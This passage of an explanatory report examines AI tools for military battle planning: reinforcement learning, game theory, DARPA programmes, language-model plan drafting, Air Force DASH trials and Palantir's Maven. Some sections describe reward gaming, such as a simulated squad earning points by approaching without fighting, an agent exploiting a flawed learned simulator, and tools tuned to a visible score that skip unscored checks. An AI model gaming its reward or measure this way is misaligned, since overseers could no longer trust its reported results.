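| Each step closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each step away from the enemy | −0.0008 |

Training took between 2.6 and 3.8 hours, well within the limit. Three of the five versions averaged rewards of 7.75 to 8.66 without killing or losing anyone. A fourth lost soldiers and killed nobody. The only version that killed any of the enemy scored 2.04, but it trained without the rewards for individual kills and losses, so its score can't be compared with the others.

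Corbett suspects that the software settled too early on a locally good route. The rewards may also have encouraged the squad to keep walking towards the enemy without ever arriving. Each step forward earns 0.002 points and a battle lasts up to 5,000 steps, so the squad can earn up to 10 points just by approaching. Destroying ten enemy soldiers earns 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5 points, and losing the squad deducts 10. Discounting makes fighting even less attractive. With the prototype's discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the 5 points for victory are worth about 0.0002 from 1,000 steps away, a tenth of the reward for one step forward.

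Corbett proposes starting the training from the leader's own plan and letting the software improve it, but has not yet tested this. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) suggests combining learned and scripted behaviour, because reinforcement learning that works in small combat simulations often performs poorly in larger ones.

RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, has compared reinforcement learning with older methods. An early study, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), found that simulated strike aircraft could learn to work with jammers and decoys against a missile site, though training sometimes collapsed. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) found that reinforcement learning typically planned worse routes through air defences than conventional optimisation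 did, but responded better to changes, such as a missile battery appearing during the flight. RAND therefore recommends reinforcement learning for producing a passable new route in seconds, which gives people time to work out a better one.

### Planning against an enemy who adapts

Search and reinforcement learning often treat the enemy as part of the scenery. Game theory treats the enemy as another planner. Suppose an attacker can go north or south, and the defender can protect only one of them. The attacker's chances of success are:

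| | North defended | South defended |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attack south | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A planner who thinks each defence equally likely will attack north, where the chance of success averages 0.55 (the mean of 0.2 and 0.9), compared with 0.5 in the south. If the defender expects this, the chance falls to 0.2. Always attacking south is safer, but it guarantees only a 0.3 chance of success.

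The attacker can do better by choosing at random. If p is the probability of attacking north, the chance of success is 0.2p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.5p when the north is defended, and 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p when the south is. The attacker's guaranteed chance of success is highest when the two are equal, at p = 4/11, where it is about 0.52 whatever the defender does. The defender can keep the attacker from doing better than this by protecting the north with probability 6/11.

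The guarantee applies before the draw and only if the result stays secret. A commander who draws "north" and meets the defenders there has only a 0.2 chance of success. The guarantee also depends on the table being complete, and these methods usually fail because nobody thought to include one of the enemy's options. If the defender can split its force and hold either attack to 0.4, for example, the guarantee drops from 0.52 to 0.4.

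Real battles have too many possible plans to list in a table. One approximation starts with a few plans for each side and adds more only when they help. In the example, the software might begin with an attack in the south against a defence in the south, where the attack succeeds with probability 0.3. The attacker's best reply is to go north, and the defender's best reply to that is to protect the north, so the software adds both plans. It then solves the game for the plans on the list and looks for better replies, stopping when it finds none. In a large game, the software has to find each reply by search or reinforcement learning, so it may miss the most dangerous one.

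An approximation that takes less computation is to draw several enemy plans at random and test against the strongest. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tried this in 50 invented scenarios, keeping the plan of the friendly side, Blue, fixed in each. Blue won 46 of the 50 against one random plan from the enemy, Red, but 41 against the best of eight. Blue's score on a separate scale, where 0.5 means the sides are equal, fell from 0.516 against one Red plan to 0.485 against the best of eight and 0.479 against the best of sixteen.

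The experiment shows that a plan's apparent quality depends on how hard someone has tried to beat it. But the north–south game is difficult because the best defence depends on where the attack comes, and Vidra and colleagues' scoring leaves this out. They give each plan its own quality score and compare the two scores, so the best Red plan is the same whatever Blue does.

Software can handle hidden information and bluffing when the rules are fixed. Dharna and colleagues recount that the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 and that its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals in six-player games. Unlike poker players, who know how many cards are in the deck, a commander may not know how many missiles the enemy has.

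### Gamebreaker and the search for an unfair advantage

DARPA's Gamebreaker programme looked for changes to a game that would favour one side, rather than for ways to play it well. DARPA defined a game as balanced if players of equal skill each win about half the time. Game companies want balance because it makes games more entertaining, but military planners want imbalance.

By this definition the north–south game is almost balanced, since the attacker wins 52 per cent of the time when both sides play well. Suppose one new weapon would raise the attacker's chance of success in the defended north from 0.2 to 0.5, and another would raise the chance in the defended south from 0.3 to 0.6. The first would raise the attacker's guarantee to 0.60 and the second to about 0.64, so the second is the better investment, although each adds 0.3 to one number in the table. The aim of Gamebreaker was software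 that could find such differences in games with thousands of numbers.

According to DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020), nine teams began work in May 2020. Defense Daily reports that each received $1 million for 18 months. According to Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help* (2020), each team's software had to unbalance one commercial game, then attempt a second without the software being modified. This was a good test of whether a method was general, though the teams picked both games. Their choices included a football game, StarCraft and Command: Modern Operations, a realistic simulation of modern war that Breaking Defense says Northrop Grumman used.

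The teams were due to give their final demonstrations in August and September 2021. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but its page includes no results, not even whether any team's software succeeded in its second game. On the same page, DARPA anticipates an "AlphaMosaic" that would search for the best tactics in mosaic warfare much as AlphaGo did in the board game Go, but acknowledges that the necessary simulations did not yet exist.

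### Drafting plans with language models

A language model can read the documents staff officers use, such as orders and doctrine, and write a plan in the same form. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested this at the Army Research Laboratory with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The model received the mission, a description of the terrain, a list of every unit with its position, and short extracts from doctrine. It had to name the plan, explain it, and order each friendly unit either to move to a place and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

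The researchers tested the plans in a version of StarCraft II modified to resemble an Army attack across a river valley. The attacker gained 10 points for each of its units that crossed and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its units that retreated back across or was destroyed. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

After two rounds of human comments, the best version's average score was 3.4 per cent below a human expert's. It also beat the best earlier reinforcement learning method. That method had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this one scenario, whereas the language model produced a plan in seconds. But the language model's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods. They gave each unit one order to follow from start to finish, while the human and the learned policies could give new orders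 throughout.

The result is weaker evidence about planning against an enemy, because most of the defenders waited in fixed positions and their aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Many of the tactics also came from the human comments. One comment was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, and another was to split the main force in two and advance on the enemy's artillery.

Language models typically fail by producing plans that read well but can't work. A plan might send a fighter to refuel on its way to a radar, with a convincing justification, even though the fighter would then arrive five minutes after the jamming ends. There can also be smaller errors. In the sample plan that Goecks and Waytowich gave the model to copy, the order for an aviation unit contains an infantry unit's identification number. A constraint solver or a simple consistency check can catch both kinds of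 mistake, so it makes sense to have the model draft plans and other software check them.

Some later systems divide the work in a similar way. In the wargame agent described in *WGSR-Bench* (2025), the language model sets objectives and hand-written rules turn them into moves. On the benchmark, the example model's strategic reasoning was at an early stage, but models have improved so much since mid-2025 that this result is a poor guide to what they can do now. Vidra and colleagues tried a "council" in which five specialised planners, for areas such as intelligence and supply, each proposed a plan. Other agents attacked the proposals, and the program revised the best two. It chose a revised plan in 76 per cent of scenarios, but the revisions did not clearly reduce the pressure from the enemy's best reply. The planners sampled from a fixed menu of actions, so the experiment tested the procedure,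 not language models.

*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) notes that the US government asked small businesses in 2024 for ways to automate course-of-action work, and Corbett cites Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models for theatre-wide planning. Public evaluations have not kept up with this government interest. *WARBENCH* (2026) reports that most still look at tactical success, and warns that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground could bring back the old mistakes of attrition warfare. If the score counts only destroyed units, a plan that cites the law of war but violates it can still get full marks.

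### SCEPTER: faster simulations for larger battles

DARPA's SCEPTER programme addresses the difficulty that limits both search and learning, which is that realistic simulators are slow. Its name stands for Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency, and "engine" refers to chess engines. The aim is to find surprising plans by exploring simplified versions of trusted simulations. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) describes how three contractors approached it:

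- Charles River Analytics combined machine learning with rules of thumb from human experts, much as a driver considers turning left or right and ignores the angles in between.
- Parallax Advanced Research had experts draw flowcharts of events and the plausible responses to each. A retired Air Force master sergeant drafted one with almost a thousand events. The software doesn't need to understand the story, only which event can follow which and how good or bad each one is.
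- BAE Systems ran detailed military simulators, then used the data to build a simpler model that runs much faster. People decide which details the simple model can leave out.

Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that Charles River Analytics' contract is worth $9.9 million (*Charles River Analytics to develop machine-generated battle planning*) and that BAE's is worth $8.3 million.

According to DARPA's *SCEPTER* page, the programme can explore scenarios with up to 10,000 agents at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed. A 24-hour battle would then take between 0.9 and 8.6 seconds, so an hour-long run could cover about 400 to 4,000 battles. This is impressive if the simplified battles still resemble the detailed ones. One way to simplify is to let units affect only their neighbours, which works for infantry in a village but could miss a jammer that affects radios 200 kilometres away.

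BAE's approach also lets the software exploit a second set of mistakes, those in the simplified model. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and even made fireballs disappear as they formed, but none of this worked in the real game. Military planning software could similarly find a route on which the simplified air defences never fire.

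DARPA has published the programme's speed and methods but no measure of how good its plans are. In 2023 the programme's manager, Aaron Kofford, called it "a pretty crazy idea" and said military planners would decide whether it was useful.

### When the simulator is also the judge

The plan that scores highest in a large search is likely to be one that the simulator overrates. Suppose software tests 1,000 plans that each have a true 0.5 chance of success, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the top plan will appear to have a 0.82 chance of success. A larger search increases this overestimate because it is likely to include bigger errors.

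A second simulator can expose the problem. If its errors are independent of the first one's, it will rate the winning plan at about 0.5 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both simulators use the same figures for missile accuracy, it will rate the plan at about 0.66. SCEPTER is supposed to check its few best plans in detailed, trusted simulators and then have people review them. For a model like BAE's, the detailed simulator can catch errors introduced by the simplification, but not those the simple model inherited from the detailed one.

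Human reviewers can catch some simulator errors if they watch the simulated battle instead of just reading the score. An officer would notice tanks driving across an impassable valley or a squad that never reaches the enemy. Subtler errors are harder to spot, especially when the software is meant to surprise experts. If a plan looks strange, the reviewer has to decide whether it is a real discovery or the result of a fault in the simulator, and should be able to check which assumption it depends on. For example, if a plan's chance of success drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when the enemy radar's range increases by 5 per cent, the plan isn't safe to use unless someone knows that range very precisely.

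Such tests also reveal faults in the evaluation itself. Vidra and colleagues changed a setting meant to alter how their benchmark described a scenario, but the plans' scores did not change at all because the program stored the setting and never used it. They repaired the fault and reported it. If they had compared only average scores, they might have concluded that their planners were unusually robust.

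The Air Force intends to use the same tools for both sides in its wargames, the department's director of studies and analysis, Eliahu Niewood, said on 30 November 2026 (Losey 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). This will give Blue a more active opponent than the fixed patrols in many published experiments. But if both sides' software shares a blind spot, Red will never attack it, so Blue won't learn to defend it. Niewood also said that the Air Force doesn't really know how to represent the fog of war, even for its own side, and suggested that AI imitations of commanders might help.

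The best check would be to record a simulator's predictions and compare them with what happens. If it gives a 0.8 chance of success to 50 attacks in live exercises and only 28 succeed, planners know it is too optimistic. Real combat provides much less data for this comparison. Zhang and colleagues point out that air forces have flown few missions, by the standards of machine learning, against air defences and that virtually all succeeded, so the records contain very little about how such missions fail.

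## Experiments that compared AI planning tools with human staff

Since April 2025 the Air Force has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies write AI tools for a particular decision, and battle managers work through simulated problems with and without them. Unlike DARPA's trials of planning software, these experiments have led to published comparisons with people, and some of the reported differences are very large.

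### Dividing battle management into decisions

Each experiment covers one or more steps of the Transformational Model, a description of command and control that the ABMS team began building in 2022. The model is a method of analysis, though some press accounts call it AI. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the model divides command and control into 52 subfunctions. Each subfunction is a specific decision and the information needed to make it. Thirteen of them belong to battle management.

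Officials told FedScoop they wanted such a model before buying software because companies had been demonstrating tools built on flawed or outdated ideas of how battle management works. They said these tools could have led commanders to make bad decisions faster.

The experiments have covered three of the 13 subfunctions:

- **Perceive actionable entity:** work out which actions against a target, or in support of a friendly unit, are possible, permissible and desirable.
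- **Match effectors:** rank the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action.
- **Generate battle courses of action:** add the support that each match needs, and arrange everything in time.

If an enemy radar switches on, the first tool might suggest destroying or jamming it. For destroying it, the second might rank a bomber above a ship's missile. The third would then add a tanker and an escort for the bomber and set the timings. The first step sets the goal, the second is pairing, and the third is planning.

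The Air Force began measuring how people performed these tasks well before DASH. In December 2022, staff at the Shadow Operations Center, its battle management laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base, timed crews as they used existing systems to match effectors. SIGNAL Media's *Figuring Out the Human Side of Command and Control* describes the method as running a scenario on the old system, repeating it with new technology, and comparing time and accuracy. Specialists also studied stress with a device that counts blinks. Tina Hicks, who led the work, said that four people might do the same task in four different ways, so the comparison was sometimes "apples-to-pears". A notice from the U.S. Air Force (2024) lists an experiment report dated 13 February 2024, apparently on the same function, but the report is controlled and the public can't read it.

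### DASH 1: a sevenfold speed-up

The first DASH, in April 2025, dealt with perceiving actionable entities. Four company teams and a team of Air Force programmers wrote the software, and American and Canadian air battle managers used it. The battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their usual tools, then worked through "similar but not identical" scenarios with the new software.

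*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the official account, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold with the software. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the ABMS team, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

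If Cannon meant the error rate, the software made more mistakes in total. For example, if people produced 10 solutions, 8 valid and 2 invalid, software with the same error rate and three times as many valid solutions would produce 24 valid and 6 invalid ones.

DASH 1 is better evidence than the 2020 ABMS demonstration because it had a baseline, while officials in 2020 compared their results with a general estimate of normal practice. But the baseline came first, so by the second phase the battle managers had practised on one scenario and spent days explaining the problem to programmers. The second set of scenarios may also have been easier or harder. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, though it could account for part of the gain. Henley doesn't give the number of crews or the actual times, so outsiders can't estimate how much practice contributed.

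### DASH 2: the 400-fold figure

In July 2025 six companies and the laboratory's own programmers built tools for matching effectors. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on a visit, describes a scenario in which American forces attack targets on the enemy's side and then withdraw. The crews could choose from Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft. They tried the tools in 45-minute simulations, often with the programmers sitting beside them. The software ranked the options for each task, often with reasons.

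Major General Robert Claude, a member of the ABMS team, told reporters that staff using traditional methods had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools had produced 10 in "roughly eight seconds". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference from these figures, which work out to one course of action every 320 seconds for the staff and one every 0.8 seconds for the AI tools.

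The Air Force's other figures are harder to reconcile with Claude's. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the ABMS team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and offered 30 times as many solutions. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At the rate Claude gave, people would produce about 11 plans an hour, and 30 times that is about 340, far fewer than 6,000. Working 16 times faster would cut 16 minutes to one, though Ohlund's figure may include the time a person takes to read the list and choose. The Air Force has not explained the difference.

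Any of these ratios would be a big improvement, but the 400-fold figure is the least useful for judging how soon a commander can act. It measures output, and 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, when a commander needs only one that works.

Officials also described the quality of the plans differently. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was as accurate as people. Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because people make mistakes too. About 70 per cent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, so a list of 300 would contain about 90 bad ones, too many for a battle manager to find during a fight. The tools ranked their options, so the most useful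 figure would be how often the top one was valid, but the Air Force hasn't published it.

Ohlund said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised that company's figure from 70 to more than 90 per cent. This is plausible for code written in two weeks, but Ohlund made the estimate after seeing the mistakes. Testing the repaired tool on new problems would show whether the fix worked more generally.

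Some errors came from the data. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which suggested that the Air Force could organise its data better. The companies also struggled to combine the different data sources, and one team wanted the government to release the data earlier.

Apart from speed, the clearest benefit was a wider range of options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk, and DARPA had hoped ACK would suggest such alternatives. Mucheberger added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so some of the people who set the human baseline were working outside their own field.

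### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

In the third experiment, in September 2025, participants had to produce full courses of action. Six companies and a military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their base. Others were obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

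Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software could produce a plan in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met both standards.

Luck is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Henley doesn't give the number of plans, but if the two figures are proportions rounded to the nearest whole per cent, the tool must have submitted at least 29 plans and the people at least 21. Even with samples that small, chance would produce such a gap only about once in 10,000 trials, if each plan counts as a separate test. The doubts about the result concern what the Air Force compared.

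The comparison was between the best of seven teams' tools and typical human performance. The highest of several scores tends to be inflated, as does the score of the top plan in a large search. If seven equally good tools each had a true success rate of 80 per cent and each submitted 30 plans, the luckiest would score about 90 per cent on average. Henley doesn't report the other tools' scores or the best human crew's. It is also unclear whether the most accurate tool was the fastest. Ohlund said that the tools were "up to 90% faster", which would cut 19 minutes to just under two. Producing a plan in under a minute would require a cut of at least about 95 per cent.

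Ohlund acknowledged the other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken people beyond their normal training and put them under pressure. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and tables showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. People often forgot or misremembered the details, but Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

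But the company behind the 97 per cent score had first put all the briefing's data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. The human staff had to use the documents as they were. Giving them a searchable table of weapons might have raised their score considerably, and it would have shown how much of the tool's advantage came from planning and how much from looking things up.

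The unfamiliar problems were realistic in one respect, since Air Force crews in a war would also have to deal with other services' weapons and too little time. The 48 per cent figure is therefore a reason to worry about how ready such crews are today, but it is a low standard for judging whether software can replace a staff of specialists who know the weapons and have worked together for years.

The data were also simpler than in a real operation, because the Air Force used unclassified approximations of weapons' performance so that companies and allies could take part. A planning program can read classified data as easily as unclassified data only if someone has prepared both with equal care.

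The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff supplied its effects by hand, for example by telling participants that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. Ohlund said that weather was not a primary focus. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the laboratory, described it as an important part of the experiment. A notice that an airfield has closed gives the consequence of the weather, so a tool doesn't have to infer from a forecast that cloud will block an infrared sensor. Failing to make that kind of inference is close to the mistake Claude had described two months after DASH 2. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making that mistake.

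The Air Force has not published its scoring rules either. It is unclear who judged the plans, whether the judges knew which ones came from software, and how serious a flaw had to be for a plan to fail. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A plan could evidently be useful, and perhaps pass as viable, while still needing work. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, but Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

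In November 2025 the laboratory tested more mature tools under harder conditions at an event called Capstone 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*, the scenario included bad weather, closed air bases and shortages of aircraft and weapons. Maverick, a Palantir program, was meant to match effectors automatically. Finney said the tools helped operators make faster and more accurate decisions, but DefenseScoop gives no times or error rates.

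### MASH: three tools in a row

The first three experiments tested the three decisions separately. In May 2026 the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) tested them together. Six companies and the laboratory's programmers supplied the tools, and Space Force personnel worked alongside Air Force battle managers for the first time in the series. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation used three tools from different teams, one for each decision.

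The Air Force Research Laboratory built the orchestrator, the software that passed data between the companies' tools. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, writes that the laboratory also set a common programming interface and architecture. Battle managers saw the same screen whichever company's program was running behind it, and the government could in principle replace one tool without replacing the others.

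This is good evidence of composition, though of an easier kind than DARPA had pursued. For MASH, the companies wrote new programs for a common interface that the government had chosen, whereas STITCHES was meant for finished systems whose owners had never agreed on a standard. MASH also connected planning programs to one another, which is simpler than connecting them to radars and launchers in the field.

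When planning tools are chained together, each can pass its errors to the next. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and no later tool can repair an earlier error, the whole chain is right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). A high score in a single-function experiment therefore doesn't mean that the combined tools will score as high.

The order of the steps also matters because, as in ACK's marketplace, the support a weapon needs can change which weapon is best. MASH allows for this by having its third tool go through the ranked matches in turn and add support to each. The third tool can find the best plan if the right weapon is on the list, but it won't restore a weapon that the second tool left out.

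The best-known result comes from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking, and that with the tool they completed five or six. If the total time was the same, each task took 8 to 12 minutes. This measure is more useful than plans per second because it appears to include the people's own work. But it is one officer's report, and during the intervening week the team had practised and the programmers had improved the tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the early trends resembled those of previous experiments and that the analysis was continuing.

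Joining the tools didn't give the crews more authority. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager can't order a space or cyber attack, only prepare options for a commander who can. A plan that combines a bomber with a cyber attack may be ready in minutes but still have to wait for two approvals.

### The July 2026 experiment

The next DASH took place in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading a mixed crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that competing companies' applications again ran through the orchestrator. The government owns the orchestrator, so a supplier can't use control of the connections to keep rivals out. The designers intend for tools that do well to move from this unclassified setting to classified networks.

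Software from the research laboratory measured each run as it happened, both with and without the companies' tools. This gave programmers quick feedback, which helps improve a product but is a drawback in a final test, because a team that sees its score after every run can adjust its program to suit the measure. If faster plans score higher, for instance, the tool may become faster but omit an unscored check.

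The problems had also changed. Ohlund said the experiment "focused on game theory" and the crews faced ambiguous situations with no perfect answer. The rules of engagement could change during a run. These conditions are closer to a real fight, where the quality of a plan depends partly on how the enemy responds. They also make a score like DASH 3's harder to interpret, because two judges who agree that a bomber has enough fuel can still disagree about whether to risk it.

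Henley gives no figures for speed, validity or errors. Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part in the experiment, said its data confirmed that air and space battle managers face the same basic mental challenges, and that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. According to Henley's caption, a photograph from 22 July shows specialists analysing the operators' workload. Their results would be valuable because a tool can save time and still leave its user more tired or less aware of the battle. Specialists also collected workload data during DASH 2, but the official accounts of both experiments omit the measurements.

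### What a stronger trial would measure

Software can very likely draft these plans much faster than people. A better trial would focus on whether the final decisions improve, and would compare crews with and without the tools more fairly. Half the crews would use the tools first and half would use them second, so that practice helped both conditions equally. The organisers would assign scenarios to the two conditions at random.

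It would also test people and software separately and together. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, includes a study that compared four kinds of team: people only, two people with one AI, one person with two AIs, and AI only. The headline comparison in DASH 3 was between a tool's plans and people's plans. If the tool's plans are 97 per cent valid, a crew that edits them might raise the figure to 99 or lower it to 90, and the Air Force needs to know which before it decides how crews and the tool should work together.

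The comparison should also include conventional software, since a database and a constraint solver can look up a missile's range and check a bomber's fuel. If those tools raised the human score from 48 to 85 per cent, only the improvement beyond 85 per cent could be attributed to AI.

Two judges should score each plan independently, without knowing who or what produced it. The organisers should publish their criteria in advance and report the result for every tool. Civilian researchers have done something similar in studies of AI at work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment on teamwork, which means the researchers put their plan on record before they had the results. The Air Force could keep the scenarios secret and still publish the criteria and the number of plans.

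The organisers should time each problem from its arrival to a firm decision, and record the time spent preparing data separately. If a company needs 40 hours to clean up the briefing and its tool then saves 18 minutes per problem, it takes about 133 problems to recover the time. That is a good use of time if the data stay valid for a month, but a poor one if the enemy changes its jammers every few days.

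The plans should then be carried out against a simulated enemy that reacts, which would expose plans that look sound on paper but are easy to counter. Live sensor data would show how the tools cope with gaps and errors. Ringleader, a series of exercises that the Air Force announced in February 2026, could be a setting for this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New 'Ringleader' Exercise Series to Test DAF Battle Network* reports that the exercises will use live data from satellites, aircraft, ground sensors and commercial systems to test whether the DAF Battle Network can complete long-range kill chains at scale. Adding crews who work without the AI tools would make a comparison possible.

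The most informative test of the orchestrator would be to replace one company's tool with another that had never been used with the adjacent tools in the chain. The organisers could measure how long the replacement took and how many valid plans the new chain produced. They could also cut the connection between two tools halfway through a run and see whether the crew noticed that the plan on the screen was out of date.

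## Pairing and planning software in military service

None of the tools in the Air Force's 2025 experiments was ready for operational use, but the US military already had software in service that matches weapons to targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video with AI. US forces used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven routinely performs two of the five functions that software might take over, connecting and pairing. It also drafts plans for individual strikes, but people still do most of the planning for a full day of air operations, using older tools.

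### One target in Maven

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven in public in March 2026. A targeting task runs roughly as follows, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026):

1. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A person checks the label.
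2. With a few clicks, the user nominates the target, which moves it into a digital queue for review.
3. The software proposes and ranks the units that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user selects one.
5. The user orders the strike, then watches the result through the same video and satellite feeds.

According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, the ranking component is called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and takes into account which munition suits the target.

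Suppose an image taken five minutes ago shows a mobile rocket launcher beside a village, and such launchers usually move after half an hour. Three units could attack it in the 25 minutes left:

| Option | Distance | Time to strike | Munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket battery | 65 km | 6 minutes | Guided rocket, large warhead |
| F-16 fighter | 180 km | 14 minutes | Guided bomb, large warhead |
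| MQ-9 drone | 100 km | 22 minutes | Missile, small warhead |

The rocket is fastest. A user who worries about the village would prefer the drone's small missile, which would arrive with three minutes to spare. But if the commander and a lawyer need five minutes to approve the strike, the missile would arrive after 27 minutes, when the launcher has probably gone. Saving time on the comparison can therefore make a more careful strike possible, if people use the time saved for checking.

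CSIS does not explain how the recommender handles several targets that compete for one weapon. If it ranks weapons for each target separately, it can make the same mistake as the commander in the two-weapon example, who took the best single shot first.

Errors can enter at the first step. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* covers a 2024 report that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the current models. Soldiers in one exercise noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm perform worse, and the developers adjusted it.

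### Twenty people instead of two thousand

That exercise was part of Scarlet Dragon, a series in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The saving is probably real, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. Scarlet Dragon ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, and no enemy was shooting back or hiding among civilians.

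Much of the gain may also have come from connecting data rather than from AI recommendations. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, software that cut collection from 97 hours to 7 would reduce a 100-hour job to 10 hours without speeding up the analysis.

Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to strike a target or dismiss it. If a cell of 20 people worked at that rate, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

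### Maven's position in 2026

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. In a March 2026 memorandum, deputy defence secretary Stephen Feinberg ordered officials to finish making Maven a programme of record by the end of September, a status that gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

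In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, on any network they are authorised to use. Terrill (2026) writes in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Corps's earlier licence covered only selected units on one secret network. The number of users is a poor measure of how much pairing the software does, because the Marines also use Maven for other tasks, such as filing situation reports.

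NATO's own version of Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, having met all the requirements of NATO's operational command and gained security approval for classified networks, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. NATO keeps its data on its own servers, and the platform supports models from the French company Mistral and from Meta. Rozouvan describes only one use in a 2026 exercise, which was to automate the exercise's script and the opposing side's responses. The milestone therefore shows that NATO is cleared to use the platform for operations, but not how well the platform pairs weapons with targets.

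### Agent Network

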